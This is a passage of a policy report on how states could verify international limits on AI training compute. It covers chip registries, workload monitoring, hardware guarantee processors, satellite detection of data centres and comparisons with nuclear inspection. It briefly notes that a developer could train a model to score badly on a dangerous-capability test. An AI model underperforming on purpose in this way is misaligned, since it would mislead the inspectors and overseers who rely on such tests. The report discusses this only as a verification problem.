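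China also has little reason to trust a system that its rival controls. In 2025 it accused Nvidia of building backdoors, or hidden ways in, to its chips. A commenter on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quoted the allegation that the chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. A tracking law makes the location-tracking allegation more plausible to Chinese buyers, even if the signing function can only answer a ping. CSET's proposed operator would be independent of Nvidia, but BIS would certify it, so Beijing would hardly see it as neutral.

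The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, notes that governments can link verification to enforcement because they can restrict access to compute, but that this ability also makes compute contested. Each side would want to know that the registry would not also be used to identify customers to cut off.

Nuclear treaties offer a different model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the parties reported the number, types and locations of the weapons that a treaty limited. Each side then regularly checked the other's reports with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. Neither side had to trust the other's records or rely on a company in the other's country to check them.

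Chips are much smaller and far more numerous than missiles, so rivals would probably begin with large data centres. Each state would declare its sites and the number and type of chips in each, and inspectors from the other side or an international body would check a random sample. If they used signal timing, each side could run its own landmark servers and compare the results. The speed of light is the same for both sides, but the chips' keys would be harder to verify because an American designer gives its chips their keys. Chinese inspectors would need a way to confirm that each key belonged to one real chip, and might rely on physical fingerprints if Tee and Happel's method works on a large scale.

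A complete list of sites would also help an enemy choose targets. Cryptography could reduce this risk. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. A state could combine each registry entry with a secret random number, hash the result and hand over only the codes. Inspectors would choose some codes at random, and the state would reveal the entries and random numbers behind them. The inspectors could then recompute the codes to confirm that the state had not changed those entries after seeing the choice. They would learn the total number of entries and the details of those they picked, but not the rest of the list.

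Even if every declaration is accurate, a registry contains only what its members declare, so an agreement would also need a way to search for undeclared data centres, as well as a starting inventory of chips. Outside researchers have yet to locate most of the world's AI chips, many of which shipped before anyone thought of tracking them.

The March bill would help with this inventory by allowing, but not requiring, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would give the United States a start on counting the chips it has sold abroad, but for its own declaration it would still have to count the much larger number at home.

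## Using compute to verify an international agreement

A chip registry can record where chips are. States that wanted to limit AI would also have to agree on how the chips may be used and check that nobody uses them in other ways. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but no government has adopted one.

### What the proposals contain

These agreements set a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies to a training run or a facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Members would locate their AI chips and move them into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together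 anywhere else. The United States and China would form an Executive Council to govern the agreement, which other states could join later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but the two countries could also check each other by their own means.

The agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task, until developers know how to control it. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could lawfully train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

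Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the limit for their "pause button" at 10²⁵ FLOP and have a panel of experts revise it regularly. They also want chips that stop at a set amount of compute, and licences for large users. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a different design called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The two countries open their AI research to each other and then agree on what to forbid.

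How long it takes to reach a threshold depends on the number of chips:

time = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the threshold in FLOP, n the number of chips, s the speed of each in FLOP per second, and u the share of that speed that the run achieves. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 40% is a realistic share. Ten thousand H100s would therefore reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

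or about 290 days. The same formula explains the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. Sixteen H100s would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, but five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A small laboratory could keep them without supervision and pose little threat to the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals and found that compliance requires three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. The proposals focus most on monitored chips. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but two, including the pause button, have no method for finding hidden sites.

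### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

The simplest method is to station people in the data centre. Inspectors can watch the chips through tamper-proof cameras and measure the power and network traffic going in and out. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator can switch them off, and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. Because this last resort always works, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the parties can control any facility they know about.

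Shutting down a data centre is expensive because it also stops work that an agreement would permit, most of which is inference for ordinary users. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require such shutdowns, because the technical tools for verification are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres run again, so a treaty would cost its signatories less.

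One such tool is a program that recognises AI training from a chip's power use, network traffic and memory activity. According to Ansari, such programs have identified training with 95% accuracy, but only in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to evade detection.

Inspectors could also limit how much data leaves each group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. Suppose several such groups were training a model with 100 billion parameters. After each training step, they would have to exchange corrections to every parameter, about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. At one step every ten seconds, that is 20 gigabytes a second. If a group were instead running inference at 100,000 tokens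 a second, it would send out only 0.4 megabytes of text a second, 50,000 times less. A limit between these two rates would allow inference but make joint training very slow.

This method suits a high threshold better than a low one. A group of 128 H100s working alone for a year could perform 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the draft treaty's ban. Developers are also learning to train models with much less communication between machines. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

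Where training is allowed, inspectors can check a developer's account of it by repeating part of the work. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters and records the data used between copies. An inspector picks one of these copies, repeats the next stretch of training with the recorded data, and checks that the result closely matches the next copy. If the developer had made up the records for 50 of 1,000 stretches, repeating 60 stretches at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one.

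Repeating those 60 stretches takes 6% of the original compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that would occupy 10,000 H100s for 17 days. The repeat would also have to run in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such infrastructure "a tall order". Ansari rates the whole method as still needing research.

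Successfully repeating a training run shows that the declared training took place, but the developer may have done something else on other chips. Inspectors therefore need a record of how every hour of chip time was used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, except switching the chips off, depends on such records. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors effectively.

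Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its use of compute. It would log each job's user, chip type, chip-hours and code or data. It would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers or improving its models, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Dean and Larsen think this basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%.

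An error of 6% may be small enough to show that a company has moved half its compute from research to serving customers, but it is too large for checking a fixed threshold. The same percentage error lets an inspector miss more compute in a larger data centre. In a month, 100,000 H100s provide 72 million chip-hours, and 6% of that is enough for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the limit in the draft treaty.

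Some of this reporting has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

Ansari rates the main methods on a four-point scale of readiness:

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
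|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much compute a site uses | Deployable now for coarse checks |
| Recognising training from chip activity | Whether chips are training a model | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Near-term |
| Counter built into the chip | How many operations it has performed | Needs research |
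| Repeating declared training | Whether the developer's account is true | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several states, enforced by cryptography | That no large run starts without consent | Speculative |

A treaty between rivals would most need the chip counters and the proof of training, and neither is ready. Physical access can substitute for much of this technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But physical access is what states worried about their secrets are least willing to give.

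### Checking without seeing

Secrecy can limit verification even when the developer is willing to be assessed. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. The Chinese and American governments could hardly be expected to rely in this way on an evaluator from the other country.

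In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose replacing the evaluator with hardware. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the case would pass through this processor, which could count the chip's operations. It would sign and encrypt its record, then exchange it with the guarantee processors on other chips. Together, the processors could produce a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP", without revealing the exact total or anything about the training method.

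If someone tried to open the case, it would erase the secret key that the processor uses to sign its statements. The owner would still have a chip but could no longer use it to prove anything, and inspectors would notice. Ansari argues that the aim should be to make a break-in evident afterwards, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals, because a state with enough money can probably break into any device.

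Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the entire design, so both sides could study it. Both sides would also have to confirm that the factory built the chips to that design. Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan that work for American companies, so China would presumably want its own inspectors there, or the right to take apart randomly chosen chips.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. That would be much faster than waiting for new chips with built-in counters. When Ansari reviewed the closest existing technology in April 2026, which protects data while a GPU processes it, it did not yet work across many GPUs, and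 a large training run uses thousands.

Counting operations is also easier than verifying what a model can do. Petrie and colleagues would like states to prove that a model stays below a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities, again without handing over the model. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the test, which Petrie and colleagues consider very difficult to rule out without looking at the training.

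Plan A avoids the problem by giving up most of the secrecy. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls it an arms control deal at the most basic level. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or the design of a model. The parties could then write rules about whatever worried them, instead of only about what they can measure from outside. The United States would give up much of its lead in algorithms, which is hard to accept given the objection from relative gains. Anyone with hidden chips would also get the best methods without having to develop them.

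### Bringing new chips under monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each AI chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored facility. The parties would presume that any transfer outside the system is forbidden, and would halt production at factories they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because so few companies can make the chips. They also expect it to keep working if a violation comes to require fewer chips, since the parties would track every one.

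But a lower threshold leaves less room for mistakes. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A system that tracked 99.9% of them would lose 23,000 in a year, enough for two hidden sites of the size in the example above. Current export controls are far less accurate than that. Smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in two years.

Nobody can build a secret chip factory at present, but it might become possible if dangerous models one day needed only a few simple chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so searches for hidden data centres would fail before controls on factories did.

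They assume that each government enforces the rules at home, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China would need some way to inspect TSMC's plants in Arizona, and the United States would need a way to inspect SMIC's. Ansari rates monitoring chip factories as possible now, so the obstacle is mostly political.

### Finding undeclared chips

If the parties tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But that search would start from the poor records described earlier. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific buildings, though it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to owners in China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think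 investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size usually have large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on an otherwise modest building. A site a tenth as large uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features.

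The limit of 10 megawatts comes from a single study, which trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore warn against treating 10 megawatts as the smallest size that anyone can detect. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones with unpublished methods.

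Electricity records present the same difficulty. In 2023 researchers estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An inspectorate could visit all the sites in the first group within a year or two, but the second group is too large. Its smallest sites would also be hard to identify from electricity records, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power.

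Whistleblowers, sales records and building permits can also reveal a site that satellites would miss, but a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents. All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

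They conclude that the search for undeclared chips is the first of the tasks to fail as the threshold falls. The formula for training time shows where this happens. At 40% of their full speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. For runs of up to a year, satellites can therefore support a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, but not one much below it. Koopmanschap and Barten list two further proposals with high limits, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The thresholds compare as follows:

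| Proposal | Bans training above | H100s that would reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 80 |
| Pause button | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 800 |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 80,000 |

Satellites could help enforce only the 10²⁷ limit. Enforcing the draft treaty would require finding groups of 80 chips, which no known method can do reliably from outside. A state could also divide a training run between several small sites. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on searching for secret data centres. Tracking works for chips made after the agreement but is less useful for the millions that companies have already bought.

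### Why the threshold has to keep falling

A high compute limit is easier to enforce, but it may not stop the models that worry people. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would not have affected any of those models, and a site too small for satellites to find reliably could have trained one in less than a year.

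backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guessed that it would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 with the latest methods. If that is right, the most capable models of 2026 are close to the limit of what satellites can police, and the less capable ones are already below it.

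Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a given capability requires, improves every year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, this would mean:

| Years from now | Compute needed | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 7,900 |
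| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 48 days | 1,300 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 days | 220 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 32 hours | 37 |

The draft treaty uses an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, the compute needed would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years, compared with about two and a half years at the sixfold rate.

The stock of hidden chips would shrink as chips broke down if their owner could not replace them. But even if half of them failed every year, the remaining half could do three times as much as the whole stock had done the year before.

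These figures probably overstate what a secret project could do. Reaching a given capability takes experiments as well as the final training run, and a small hidden team might not know the leaders' methods. An agreement that stopped large training runs might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because that research needs compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

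The proposals handle efficiency gains differently. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have their experts lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier results with less compute. That would keep the rule relevant, but each reduction would extend it to more and smaller sites. The draft treaty would restrict the research itself. Its drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Only this measure would keep the search for hidden chips from getting harder, but it would require states to police what scientists study. Plan A would instead risk publishing the research. Its designers expected every computer large enough to exploit the published methods to be monitored, but backslashN thinks this assumption may already have failed.

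A training compute threshold also misses other ways to make a model more capable. A developer can distil a stronger model, in which case most of the compute was used in someone else's training run, or run a finished model for longer on each answer. The draft treaty addresses part of this with a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model.

Developers have begun to discuss a limit on results instead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before any further training. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would stay meaningful as algorithms improved. But Kaplan, who supports shared measures of this kind, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the later training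 that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure its loss, but could count chips without it.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Much of what nuclear inspectors do carries over to these proposals. The IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, seals containers, installs cameras and sends inspectors to about 1,300 facilities and other locations. That number is comparable to the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023.

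The IAEA has also had to deal with percentage errors in large plants. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes a year, so a measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms a year, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore cannot rely on accounts alone at such a plant, nor could they at a data centre with 100,000 chips.

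Undeclared sites were the weak point in nuclear inspection too. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the IAEA's members agreed on stronger rules, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples.

Chips have no equivalent of the samples that nuclear inspectors collect. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can find on a wall years later and use to tell how far the uranium was enriched. Once an owner has cleared a chip's memory, inspectors cannot tell from the chip whether it was used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films. They need a record made while the chip was in use, which is why so many of the proposals depend on logs and guarantee processors.

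The amount of material in a bomb depends on physics and has changed far less since 1945 than the compute needed for a given AI capability changes in a few years. Nuclear inspectors can therefore improve their methods while the amount they need to detect stays nearly the same. A stolen or illegally trained model is also harder to deal with than stolen uranium, because its owner can copy it and keep using it after inspectors have closed the data centre where it was trained. Inspectors therefore have to discover a forbidden training run before it ends. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of weapon-ready material within a month, but a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. With a year's gain in efficiency, it could reach the same capability in only five days.

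The two systems would also inspect different countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states that have given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have not, accept them only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An agreement on AI would have to start with those two countries and cover nearly all of their large data centres, including any their armed forces use.
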